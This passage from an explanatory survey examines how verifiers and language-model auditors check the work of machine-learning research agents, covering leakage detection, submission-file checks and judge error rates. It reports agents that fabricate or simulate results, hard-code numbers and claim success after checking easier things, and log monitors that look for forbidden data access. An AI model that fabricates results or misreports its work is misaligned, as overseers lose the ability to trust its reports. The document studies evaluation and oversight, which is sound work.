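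*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) also relies on planted leaks to measure leakage across 2,047 datasets. It warns that natural leaks may also inflate scores by different amounts, because they interact with the structure of the data and with long chains of preprocessing. A natural leak also usually produces a score that is too good, which is a small clue that it exists. If nobody reran the altered programs, some of the planted leaks may have lacked this clue and been harder to notice.

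The false positive rate is also uncertain, because some cases labelled sound may contain defects. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, examined every flag that a language-model auditor raised on supposedly clean items in two studies, and found that some pointed to real defects he had introduced while constructing the items. Some false alarms in the leakage test could likewise be natural leaks that the human labellers missed.

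The wording of the task also affects false alarms. In another of Dong's studies, the auditor read programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the prompt opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs in at least one of eight readings. This fell to 36.0% when the prompt named the single step as the required output. With the first prompt, the auditor had sometimes objected that one step did not solve the whole problem. However, the share of defective programs flagged also fell with the clearer prompt, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

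The table has no row for replacing the supplied data. The AI scientist systems repeatedly used a sample or invented data instead, but the researchers did not count this as leakage or test whether the model could detect it. Such replacement ought to be easier to catch, since many programs print how many rows they load and the task description specifies how many there should be.

### Checking the code before it runs

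A verifier doesn't need to wait for the log if the evidence of a leak is in the code. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning agent from Google Cloud and KAIST, a Korean university, that checks every solution for leakage before running it. The agent first gives a language model the script and prompts it to copy out the block that prepares the validation and test data, check that the program trains only on training samples, and answer "Yes Data Leakage" or "No Data Leakage". If the answer is yes, the agent uses a second prompt to get a corrected block, which its software puts back into the script.

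In one example from a Kaggle contest about passengers on a fictional spaceship, the script joined the training and test tables and filled in missing ages with the median age across both. The checker rewrote the script to use the median from the training data alone. The leak probably did little harm, because adding more passengers hardly changes a median already taken over thousands.

Another leak in the same contest was serious. Without the checker, the agent built new input columns from the column it was supposed to predict, much as in the postcode example. Validation accuracy rose from 0.819 to 0.868, but test accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.734.

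Nam and colleagues present this case as the ablation of their leakage checker. It shows how much damage a leak can do, but it covers only one contest and doesn't measure how many leaks the checker finds or how often it raises false alarms. MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of attempts on 22 MLE-bench tasks, compared with 25.8% for AIDE with the same Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The checker's contribution to that gain is unknown, because MLE-STAR also searches the web for suitable models, refines programs block by block and combines several solutions.

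A false alarm should do less harm here than in AIDE, because MLE-STAR rewrites only one block and then runs the program as usual. But after a false alarm, the second prompt states as fact that the validation and test samples are influencing training, so the model could break sound code by trying to correct it.

A second component, the data usage checker, looks for files that the program does not use. It reads the first complete solution together with the task description and adds any missing data. In a contest about the properties of materials, the agent had loaded train.csv but not the files that describe the atoms' positions. With the checker, the error fell from 0.0591 to 0.0559, about 5%. This result also comes from a single contest, but a log reader could easily miss this kind of fault. The checker's prompt also tells the model not to wrap the new code in error handling that would hide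 a failure, so a program that cannot read the extra files crashes and the debugging step can deal with the problem.

Ordinary software can find some leaks as well. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) describes a 2022 tool for static analysis, which examines code without running it. The tool detects overlap between training and test data, repeated use of the test data, and preprocessing that mixes the two sets, with an accuracy of 92.9%. This figure isn't comparable with Gemini 2.5 Flash's 80%, because they were measured on different programs. The tool does give the same answer every time, and it costs almost nothing to run. The paper also cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage errors in 30 scientific fields, so human researchers often make these mistakes too.

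Another option is to make leaks difficult to write. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* outlines a programming library that would block data preparation before the split and allow only one final assessment on each held-out set. AIRA_2's hidden evaluation has a similar effect on the postcode leak, because a program cannot use customer labels it never receives.

### Broken rules and invented results

For MLE-bench in 2024, Chan and colleagues used a language model to check logs for signs that the agent had written its predictions by hand, got help from another language model, or tried to reach forbidden data or code. The model that read the logs was GPT-4o according to their main text, but the smaller GPT-4o mini according to the appendix.

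Besides the false alarms about o1-preview's supposedly handwritten predictions, the tool flagged 11.8% of the medal-winning submissions from AIDE with Llama 3.1 for trying to reach forbidden resources. People who reviewed those flags found no real violation there either. The benchmark checks for copied code with Dolos, a conventional plagiarism detector, which compares each submission with the 50 leading public solutions. No medal-winning submission exceeded the 60% similarity threshold. Because no violations were confirmed, the exercise could measure the tool's false alarms but not how many violations it would catch.

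*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) turned 201 machine-learning workshops into open-ended research tasks and had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment.

Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the work with access to the code and logs. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, found some of the same problems from implausible numbers, such as a random method that scored 0.65 where chance would give about 0.5. The language models found more cases because they had the code, which showed that the program had generated its own results. After a human reviewer and the automated judge had both rejected one set of results, Chen and colleagues read the agent's execution log. The experiment had failed to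 run, and the agent had simulated the results instead. Agents did this even when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

With only ten tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. In a separate analysis, human annotators checked the evidence behind the judges' flags and confirmed that this agent and The AI Scientist-v2 each invented results in more than half of the tasks. But the annotators checked only flagged cases, so the count excludes any that both judges missed.

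The judges also disagreed about which system was worse. On a ten-point scale for soundness, Gemini scored The AI Scientist-v2 at 5.0 and the other agent at 2.0, while Claude scored them at 2.4 and 5.6. So a verifier's specific evidence, such as a line of code that generates fake data, seems more useful than its overall score.

### Newer agents and newer auditors

No published study seems to have rerun the 800 cases with a 2026 model, so the 74% accuracy is for a small model from 2025. Several newer studies cover parts of the question.

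In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three newer agents write 39 computer-science papers each. Two of the researchers compared each paper with the agent's files and found results or settings that did not match in 5% of the papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% by Kimi Code with K2.5. Fabrication is now far from universal, but its rate depends heavily on the agent.

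Their study also supports the finding that a paper alone is not enough. An automated reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. When language-model agents reviewed the same papers alongside their code and logs, the average fell by 0.85 points. The drop was 0.86 for Kimi Code but only 0.42 for Codex, whose papers had the fewest mismatches.

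By October 2026, outright invention was even rarer in one demanding test. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each. Of the 135 submissions, two contained hard-coded results and 15 misreported the results of baseline methods. Twelve of those 15 came from the three agents with open-weight models. Other misstatements were still common. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrong numbers in agents' papers, reports 114 integrity failures in the same test, mostly claims of work that the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

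Auditors have also improved, at least when records are well organised. The agent in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) stores checkpoints and a structured history of where each result came from. When the researchers inserted false claims into its reports, GPT-5.6 Sol detected them with an F1 score of 0.965 out of 1. F1 combines the share of false claims found with the share of flags that are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 0.75 with logs and code, but on a different task. Inserted claims may again be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers also used such auditors during the project to prevent test data from leaking and to detect forbidden downloads.

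Dong shows that a language model is needed when the report, results file and run log all agree on a wrong result. He collected 49 cases in which the three contradicted each other and 25 in which they contained the same wrong result. Ordinary code that traces each reported number to its source caught all 49 contradictions but none of the 25 consistent fabrications. The language-model auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 23 of those 25 and correctly explained the fault in 21. When someone has altered the log to match the report, comparing numbers cannot reveal the fault, so the auditor has to judge whether the work could have produced the reported numbers.

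## How does it know that a required file was written?

AutoMind's verifier uses the program's code to determine whether a required file was written, without checking the disk. Luo and colleagues define has_csv_submission as true if "the code saves the predictions on the test data" in the right folder. The value can therefore be true because the program contains a suitable line for saving the file, even if the file doesn't exist.

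The instruction to assume that the folder exists and is writable probably prevents some false rejects, since a cautious model might otherwise object to every program that doesn't create the folder first. The assumption is usually harmless, because if the folder is missing, pandas, a common Python library for tables, stops with an error and the log shows a crash. But a program can suppress that error:

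```
try:
    submission.to_csv("./submission/submission.csv", index=False)
except OSError:
    pass
print("Done. Predictions ready.")
```

This program prints its last line and exits with code 0 even if the folder is missing or the disk is full. Its code still contains a line that saves the file, so answering "true" would be defensible under the field's definition.

### Where the code and the disk disagree

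Programs usually save their predictions at the very end, so a run that stops early leaves no file even if the code is correct. A time limit can cause this, and so can the machine. Chan and colleagues saw agents overload the memory or the disk, which killed their processes. The agent's software can record how the run ended alongside what is on the disk:

```
result   = run(program, time_limit)
finished = result.ended_by_itself and result.exit_code == 0
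written  = exists("submission/submission.csv")
```

Both the crash and the file's existence are worth recording. A program may crash while drawing a final chart, after it has already saved a complete file, or it may crash during the save and leave an incomplete file.

The program may also save to the wrong place. MLE-bench grades only the file at /home/submission/submission.csv. A program that writes to the relative path submission/submission.csv reaches that location only if it starts in /home, and its code doesn't show where the agent's software started it. A test of the exact path settles the matter, and a search for stray files gives the debugging model something to work with:

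```
required = "/home/submission/submission.csv"
if not exists(required):
    strays = find("*.csv", changed_since = start_of_run)
    report("nothing at", required, "; new files:", strays)
```

Even the right file in the right place may come from an earlier run. If candidate 12 writes submission.csv and candidate 13 uses the same folder but saves nothing, an existence test still succeeds. If candidate 13 also has the better validation score, the agent may submit one program's predictions because of another program's score. Deleting the old file before each run prevents this:

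```
delete("submission/submission.csv")
run(program)
if exists("submission/submission.csv"):
    copy it to this candidate's own folder
```

The copy is necessary because the best candidate is often not the last one to run. An agent that runs several programs at once needs a separate working folder for each.

Finally, the file may be new and in the right place but have the wrong contents. Suppose the telephone program that deleted incomplete records does the same to test.csv. If the test customers have as many empty fields as the others, about 54 of the 2,500 remain, and the program saves 54 predictions. Other programs might leave cells empty or name the column "canceled". A few comparisons catch all of these:

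```
sub  = read_csv("submission/submission.csv")
test = read_csv("test.csv")
valid = columns(sub) == ["customer_id", "cancelled"]
        and sorted(sub.customer_id) == sorted(test.customer_id)
        and count_empty(sub) == 0
        and every value in sub.cancelled is 0 or 1
```

Comparing the sorted customer numbers is stricter than counting rows. A file that lists one customer twice and omits another has the right number of rows but fails the comparison.

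Many Kaggle contests supply a sample submission that shows the required columns, and AutoMind's prompts tell the coding model to load it as a template. This avoids most naming errors, but a template can be wrong. Chan and colleagues list one such case among the known issues in their code repository. In a contest about catheters in chest X-rays, the sample file lacks some columns because of a fault in the data preparation script. A check based on that template would pass a file without those columns and reject one that had them.

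Templates also contain placeholder predictions. If a program loads the template but doesn't overwrite the placeholders, it saves a correctly formatted file with none of its own predictions. Ordinary code can catch this too, by comparing the saved values with the placeholders.

### MLE-bench's version of AIDE

The original AIDE has no field for whether the required file was written. When Chan and colleagues adapted the agent for MLE-bench, they judged that its prompts put too little emphasis on submission.csv and rewrote them. Their version labels programs that don't produce the file as buggy and also takes the file into account when choosing the final program. Their list of changes doesn't specify whether the agent relies on the verifier's answer, a check of the disk, or both.

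Combining the two is less useful than it sounds. Suppose the software rejects a candidate if either source reports a missing file:

```
buggy = ... or not has_csv_submission
            or not exists("submission/submission.csv")
```

If the file is missing, the disk test rejects the candidate whatever the verifier answers. If the file is there and the software cleared the folder before the run, the verifier's answer about whether the file exists can change the outcome only by causing a false reject.

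Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the verifier regardless of which model wrote the code. They expected this to make little difference because they considered the step mainly formatting rather than reasoning. If a step is mainly formatting, ordinary code is a better choice than any language model.

### A format checker that agents often ignored

MLE-bench runs a small server on the agent's machine to check file formats. The agent sends it a file, and the server uses the benchmark's own grading code to check whether the file is valid. It returns a confirmation or an error message, but no score. MLE-bench doesn't limit the number of checks, which is safe because an agent can't use the replies to tune its predictions. Kaggle's public leaderboard does return a score, and contests often limit entrants to five submissions a day.

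Every agent's instructions described the checker, but the transcripts showed that agents did not always use it. Chan and colleagues made it a built-in action for MLAB, a general-purpose research agent, but only 44.3% of MLAB's attempts ended with a valid submission. The agent's software could instead call the checker after every run, whether or not the model had already called it.

Their 2024 results, which cover all 75 tasks, show how many attempts ended without a file and how many ended with one that the grader rejected:

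| Agent and model | No file | Invalid file | Valid file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 1.6% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 29.3% | 15.8% | 54.9% |
| AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.1% | 17.8% | 51.1% |
| AIDE, Llama 3.1 405B | 53.7% | 19.0% | 27.3% |
| MLAB, GPT-4o | 34.4% | 21.3% | 44.3% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.1% | 52.0% |

Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE nearly eliminated missing files but left the share of invalid files unchanged. In nine out of ten failures with o1-preview, the file existed, so checking that it existed could not have caught them.

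In the list of changes to AIDE, the criterion for the final choice is a "valid" file. If the agent had run every candidate's file through the format checker, it would have submitted an invalid file only when no candidate had a valid one. That may have happened in 15.6% of attempts, but it seems more likely that the agent checked only whether the file existed.

### Valid submissions since 2024

By 2026 the best agents had almost stopped failing in this way. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, compared their own agent, MARS, with AIDE and with AIRA-dojo, the system built by Toledo and colleagues. Each agent had 24 hours for each of the 75 tasks, on the same kind of machine. The shares of valid submissions were:

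| Agent | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | With Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| AIRA-dojo | 83.6% | 98.2% |
| MARS | 94.2% | 98.7% |

With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, AIRA-dojo rose to almost 100%, but AIDE stayed where it had been with o1-preview in 2024. AIDE's medal rate did rise, from 23.1% to 32.4%, so the newer model was not simply worse at the tasks inside AIDE. Something in AIDE's software or prompts probably causes the remaining failures, though the comparison doesn't identify it.

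A larger version, MARS+, which runs two searches at once on better hardware, reached 100%. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) presented an agent that also reached 100%, again on all 75 tasks but with only 12 hours for each. The paper lists the same figure for AIBuildAI, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6.

Some low rates of valid files from the same period are misleading. Du and colleagues list a rate of 50.7% for an agent called Leeroo and the same figure for its medals, which would mean that every valid file won a medal. According to the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain, Leeroo's results include failing scores inserted for incomplete sets of runs. Its low rate may therefore reflect missing results more than invalid files.

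An agent may try hundreds of programs in a search and needs only one valid file, so a 100% rate of valid final submissions doesn't mean that every program wrote one. Only 40% of the AIDE programs that Ko and colleagues recorded, most of them written by small models, produced a submission. An agent therefore still needs the checks during the search.

A valid file can also contain poor predictions. MLEvolve's submissions were all valid, but 24% of them did no better than the median human competitor. Inspect, a British government framework for testing models, has a version of Chan and colleagues' benchmark that records separately whether a submission is valid, whether it beats the median and whether it wins a medal.

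### Running the experiment again

A new, well-formed file may still not come from the work the task required. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the work again. In each of its 51 tasks, an agent gets a research paper, the paper's code and a bare virtual machine, and must set up the machine so that a particular experiment runs. A hidden checker then runs a short version of the experiment, searches the log for common errors such as crashes and missing software, and tests for the specific outputs the experiment should produce.

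One task concerns AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training a small number of extra parameters. The checker runs the paper's own training script on 64 examples for three steps. To pass, the script must run on the graphics processor without crashing and write new, non-empty output files. This rules out leftover files and files that a program created but never filled. One output file, rank_pattern.json, comes from the part of the method that decides how many parameters each layer gets, so its presence shows that this part ran.

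Five models from early 2026 made 255 attempts, of which 181 failed. The rules for reading the log caught 82 of these failures and missed the other 99, so 57% of the 173 attempts in which the rules found no error had failed. A language model might have found more in the same logs, but the study did not test this.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent had stopped by itself instead of running out of time or steps. Each agent had instructions to write a short report on the set-up. The agent reported success in 60 of these 102 cases and partial success in 32. In total, 74 attempts passed, one of them with a report of partial success. So at least 45% of the agents that stopped by themselves and reported success had failed.

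The stronger models, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini-3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stopped too early 32 times. Each time, the model had run a meaningful check and reported success, but it had checked something different from what the task required, or something easier. On the AdaLoRA task, GPT-5.3-Codex tested the method's library on a toy model, and the test passed. The hidden check failed because the paper's script needed another library, which the agent had never installed.

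Checks this thorough take a lot of work to prepare. Wang and colleagues wrote each one by hand and confirmed that a working installation would pass it. They used a language model to diagnose why attempts failed, but used only ordinary code to decide whether an attempt passed.

### Whether the contents answer the task

Format checks can't show whether a submission's values represent what the task asked for, and answering that question often does need a language model. Suppose the telephone company wants each customer's probability of cancelling, and the program saves the probability of staying instead. Every customer has a prediction, every value lies between 0 and 1, and the column names are right. The only sign of the mistake is that the average prediction is about 0.73, although 27% of past customers cancelled.

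A language model could notice this if it knew what was in the file. AutoMind's verifier doesn't, but the agent's software could add a short summary to the prompt:

```
submission.csv: written by this run, 2500 rows, format valid
column "cancelled": min 0.02, mean 0.73, max 0.99
training data: 27% of customers cancelled
```

The verifier would no longer have to infer whether the file exists, and could just check whether these predictions make sense for this task. A rule could compare the two averages in this case, but it wouldn't work for a task that requires translated sentences or tumour outlines.

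A language model can also write the file check before the search begins. Some MLE-bench tasks describe the required format only in prose, which a model could read once and turn into a test that ordinary code applies to every candidate. For their own tasks, Wang and colleagues similarly recommend having an agent derive a short test run from the paper and its code. The risk is that the check will be weaker than the task requires, as the agents' own checks often were in their results. But a person can review one check before the search far more easily than hundreds of separate verdicts afterwards.

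## How often is the verifier right?

The papers on AIDE, AutoMind and MLZero don't report how often their verifiers are right. Researchers have tested similar verifiers, which most of them call judges, on agents that handle refunds, take coffee orders, repair software or reproduce research. The percentages they report may not hold for machine-learning logs, but the same testing methods apply, and a verifier can be made to look better than it is in several of the same ways.

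### Where the correct answers come from

To test a verifier, researchers need runs whose true state they know. They can have people read the runs, but people miss faults, and a real fault that only the verifier finds is then counted as a false alarm. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 conversations between customers and an ordering agent. One marked 15 conversations as defective and the other marked 9, with 8 in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

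Researchers can also check a verifier against a known outcome, such as whether a software repair passes the project's tests. This takes little work, but tests are sometimes wrong too. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave another language model 175 repairs that had failed their tests but that most verifiers had accepted, along with the developers' own fixes. The model's verdict differed from the test result in 41 cases (23%). In 18 of these, its answer included the possibility that the tests may have required more than the bug report did.

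The third method is to insert a fault into a sound run. This gives an exact label and leaves the original run for comparison, but inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Flagging faults that it could not see

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into runs from a simulated support desk. A fixed script handles each refund request correctly in six steps: identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. To insert a fault, software changes one step and replays the run so that later tool results fit the change. This produced 400 labelled runs, 100 sound and 300 with one fault each.

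The verifier was Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters. One version saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Another saw every step and had instructions to check each one against the written procedure. The table gives the share of faulty runs that each version flagged:

| Inserted fault (50 runs each) | Reply changes? | Flagged from the reply | Flagged from all steps |
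|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |

In the first four rows, the reply is identical to the sound run's, so the reply-only verifier had no evidence of the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs because it flags many replies whether or not anything is wrong, including 13 of 17 sound full-price refunds. The two faults with rates above 70% occur only in runs where a refund is due, which this verifier tended to flag even when they were sound.

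Mohammadi exposes this with a measure called paired discrimination:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their sound originals flagged)

Δ is zero for the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. Comparing the true positive rate with the overall false positive rate would not have shown this. The verifier flagged 76% of runs with wrong refunds and 33% of all sound runs, an apparent difference of 43 points that disappears only when each faulty run is compared with its own original.

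A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, has the same problem in an extreme form. With the full record and the instruction to check each step, it flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs but also all 100 sound ones.

The 14B verifier with the full record flagged all 200 faults in the first four rows and none of the 100 sound runs. It differed from the reply-only version in both its input and its instructions, so Mohammadi later tested the effect of each separately. With the step-by-step instruction but only the reply, Δ stayed at essentially zero. With the full record but a question only about the reply, Δ was 69 percentage points. With both the full record and the step-by-step instruction, it was 100.

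The last row covers invented promises, which that instruction left out. The verifier caught one of the four, a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case it judged all six steps correct and passed a reply that claimed the agent had cancelled a subscription, though no subscription appears anywhere in the run. Taking a majority vote over three readings tripled the time and brought no measurable gain, because the verifier had not flagged 32 of the 42 missed promises in any of the three readings.

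### What carries over to program logs

If two runs give a verifier the same input, a better model or prompt cannot help it tell them apart. The telephone program that suppresses its save error has the same code and prints the same log whether or not the folder exists. AutoMind's verifier therefore cannot have any paired discrimination for that missing file, no matter how many missing files it flags.

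Most faults in a program change the verifier's input, because AIDE and AutoMind include the code in the prompt. A paired test would measure whether the verifier detects these faults. For example, one could insert the line that deletes incomplete records into a sound telephone program, run both versions and have the verifier judge each. If it flagged the faulty version in 80% of such pairs and the original in 30%, Δ would be 50 percentage points. The test requires sound originals, which the support desk's script guarantees but which are hard to ensure with ordinary machine-learning programs.

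The perfect scores from the support desk are unlikely to carry over to AIDE. Each support-desk fault broke a rule written in the verifier's prompt, and the runs were about six steps long. AIDE's prompt has no rule about how many rows a program may drop, or about calculating postcode rates before splitting the data.

Even at the support desk, natural faults were harder to catch than inserted ones. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking verifier flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution. This never happened in the runs with inserted faults.

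Newer verifiers can do very well on paired tests. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs by a personal-assistant agent for *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. Their verifier, Sauron, flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones, so Δ is 95 points. Sauron looks up evidence in both the record of the run and the final state of the agent's environment, and a separate step checks each claim against its source. Like the support-desk verifier but unlike AIDE's, Sauron grades runs against specific written criteria.

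### Agreement by chance

Papers often report a verifier's rate of agreement with a reference. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two ways of checking whether an agent's answer is supported by what its tools returned. The agents answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects. Under the first method, a rule, an answer is grounded if every name, file path and number in it appears in some tool's output. Under the second, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the record supported every claim. For the same runs, the two methods agreed 77.6% of the time.

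That sounds respectable, but both rejected most answers, so they would often have agreed by accident. The model called 6.4% of answers grounded and the rule 20.9%. If the two verdicts had nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement would be

0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 0.754.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two have covered:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09.

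A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A verifier that called every answer ungrounded would have agreed with the rule 79.1% of the time, more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. The two people who labelled 80 conversations had almost the same level of agreement expected by chance, 74%. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, which gives a kappa of 0.61.

Elkoussy and Perez's own figures don't support their conclusion that satisfying the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the model to accept an answer. If every answer the model accepted had also satisfied the rule, the two would have disagreed on only 14.5% of answers, the difference between their acceptance rates, and agreed on 85.5%. They agreed on 77.6%, which means that about 4% of all answers passed the model's check but failed the rule, while only 2.5% passed both. The two checks seem to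 measure largely different things. The rule also accepts any refusal to answer that contains no names, paths or numbers, so it is not a reliable standard for judging the model.

### When faults are rare

The test by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah gave a true positive rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 30%, with faults in half of the cases. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 runs are faulty. The verifier flags 78 of these and 270 of the 900 sound runs, so only 78 of its 348 flags, or 22%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of the runs is faulty, the share of correct flags is

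*p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this formula to Luo's verifier and to Sauron:

| Share of runs that are faulty | Correct flags at 78% and 30% | Correct flags at 97% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 98% |
| 25% | 46% | 94% |
| 10% | 22% | 84% |
| 5% | 12% | 72% |
| 1% | 3% | 33% |

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few faults. If one run in ten is faulty, raising the true positive rate from 78% to 100% would increase the share of correct flags from 22% to 27%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 37%. A pass is also more trustworthy than a flag at this fault rate, since only 22 of the 652 passed runs (3.4%) are faulty.

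Small tests leave the false positive rate very uncertain. The support-desk verifier raised no false alarms in 100 sound runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, the share of its flags that are correct could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. By the same statistical method, showing that the false positive rate is below 1% would take about 370 sound runs with no false alarms.

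### A test on execution logs

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) is the closest test to the work of a log-reading verifier, but its scores are now out of date. It had agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Each agent had to supply a script that runs its experiments, and the researchers ran this script on a fresh machine and saved the log. A rubric broke the 20 papers down into 8,316 yes-or-no requirements, and a language model judged each requirement separately. The researchers tested this verifier by comparing its answers with those of human experts.

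There are three kinds of requirement, and the verifier saw different files for each:

| Question | Main evidence | F1, o3-mini | F1, o1 | F1, random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the code a correct implementation? | Source code and script | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Did this step actually run? | Source code, script and log | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Do the results match the paper? | Script, log and output files | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

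Both models did best when they compared recorded results with a stated expectation and worst when they had to decide from source code alone whether an implementation was correct. But the requirements about results were also easier to judge, because agents at the time met almost none of them and a missing result is easy to recognise.

The questions were also far narrower than AIDE's. A typical question was whether the program had evaluated a particular method on every data set in the paper, and the verifier had the paper to compare with. Splitting the work this way cost about $66 per submission with o3-mini, which is hardly practical after every run of an agent.

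### Defects that the verifier noticed and the software ignored

*Catching One in Five* concerns an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model reads each test conversation, and a separate gate marks the conversation as a pass or a fail. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues read the transcripts and found nine recurring problems, two of which the automatic system had caught. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate reported none.

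The undetected defects mostly involved several turns of a conversation. In one scenario, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order. To judge the agent's response, a verifier has to connect the allergy with the items in the cart. Problems within a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, were more likely to be detected.

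But the language model had flagged many of the defects. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The notes had no effect, because the gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns no response or breaks a hard-coded check. The zero out of 23 is therefore the detection rate of the whole system, and is weak evidence of what the model can recognise.

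AIDE could similarly miss a defect that its verifier had reported. If the verifier wrote in the summary field that the telephone program had trained on only 171 customers but set is_bug to false, AIDE would accept the run. A separate field for data loss would help if the software acted on it.

Connecting the notes to the gate might have caused a different problem, because many of the notes were probably false alarms. The model suspected a bug in 57% of the conversations, while the two human labellers found defects in 11% and 19% of their sample. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the notes were false alarms.

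### A fixed verifier and a better agent

A verifier's error rates also depend on whose work it checks. Li collected repairs for 250 software bugs from 35 versions of one coding agent, most of which differ in the language model they use. Three language models read each bug report and repair, without a log, and predicted whether the repair would pass the tests. Their error rates varied widely from agent to agent:

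| Verifier | Median false accept rate | Range across agents | Median false reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

The verifiers accepted a larger share of failed repairs from stronger agents. When Li compared failed repairs of the same bugs, the false accept rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Eight versions of a second coding agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern. This is likely because stronger agents make more convincing mistakes, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Showing the verifiers the agent's closing message made no measurable difference on average.

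A verifier can make an upgrade look better than it is. For one change to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a drop of 0.4 points in the share of bugs solved, too small to distinguish from no change. With GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol as verifiers, the same change appeared to raise that share by 8.0 and 9.6 points, respectively.

One might try to fix this by measuring the verifier's error rates on the old agent and correcting the results for the new one. Suppose a verifier accepts 85% of the old agent's correct repairs and 50% of its faulty ones. The standard correction is

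estimated success rate = (acceptance rate − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50).

The old agent solves 65% of the bugs and the new one 70%. The new agent's mistakes are more convincing, so the verifier accepts 60% of its faulty repairs and 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 77.5% of its repairs overall. The formula converts this to a success rate of 78.6%, so the new agent appears to be 13.6 points better than the old one when it is actually 5 points better. Dividing by 0.35 almost triples the error from the outdated rate. In Li's data, this correction raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons less accurate.

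An agent like AIDE faces the same risk when someone replaces its coding model and keeps the old verifier. Li recommends checking a fresh random sample of both versions' work, with 40 tasks as a rough minimum. Detecting a five-point difference takes many more tasks. In one of Li's examples, which has a pool of 300 tasks, it would require checking about 217 without a verifier and 202 with one.

A verifier may also apply a different standard from the test. In Li's customer-service data, GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks under the benchmark's own scoring, but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the verifier. The agents' written policy forbids calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude often broke this rule, and GPT-6 Sol often cited that when it rejected Claude's work, but the benchmark's scoring does not count these violations. AIDE does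 not define "bug", so the same kind of disagreement could arise there.

### Finding the faulty step

A debugging model benefits from knowing where a run went wrong. In the support-desk runs, the step-checking verifier named the exact step for every fault it detected, except in runs that had stopped early. Each support-desk run had one inserted fault in a short script. Natural failures are much harder to locate.

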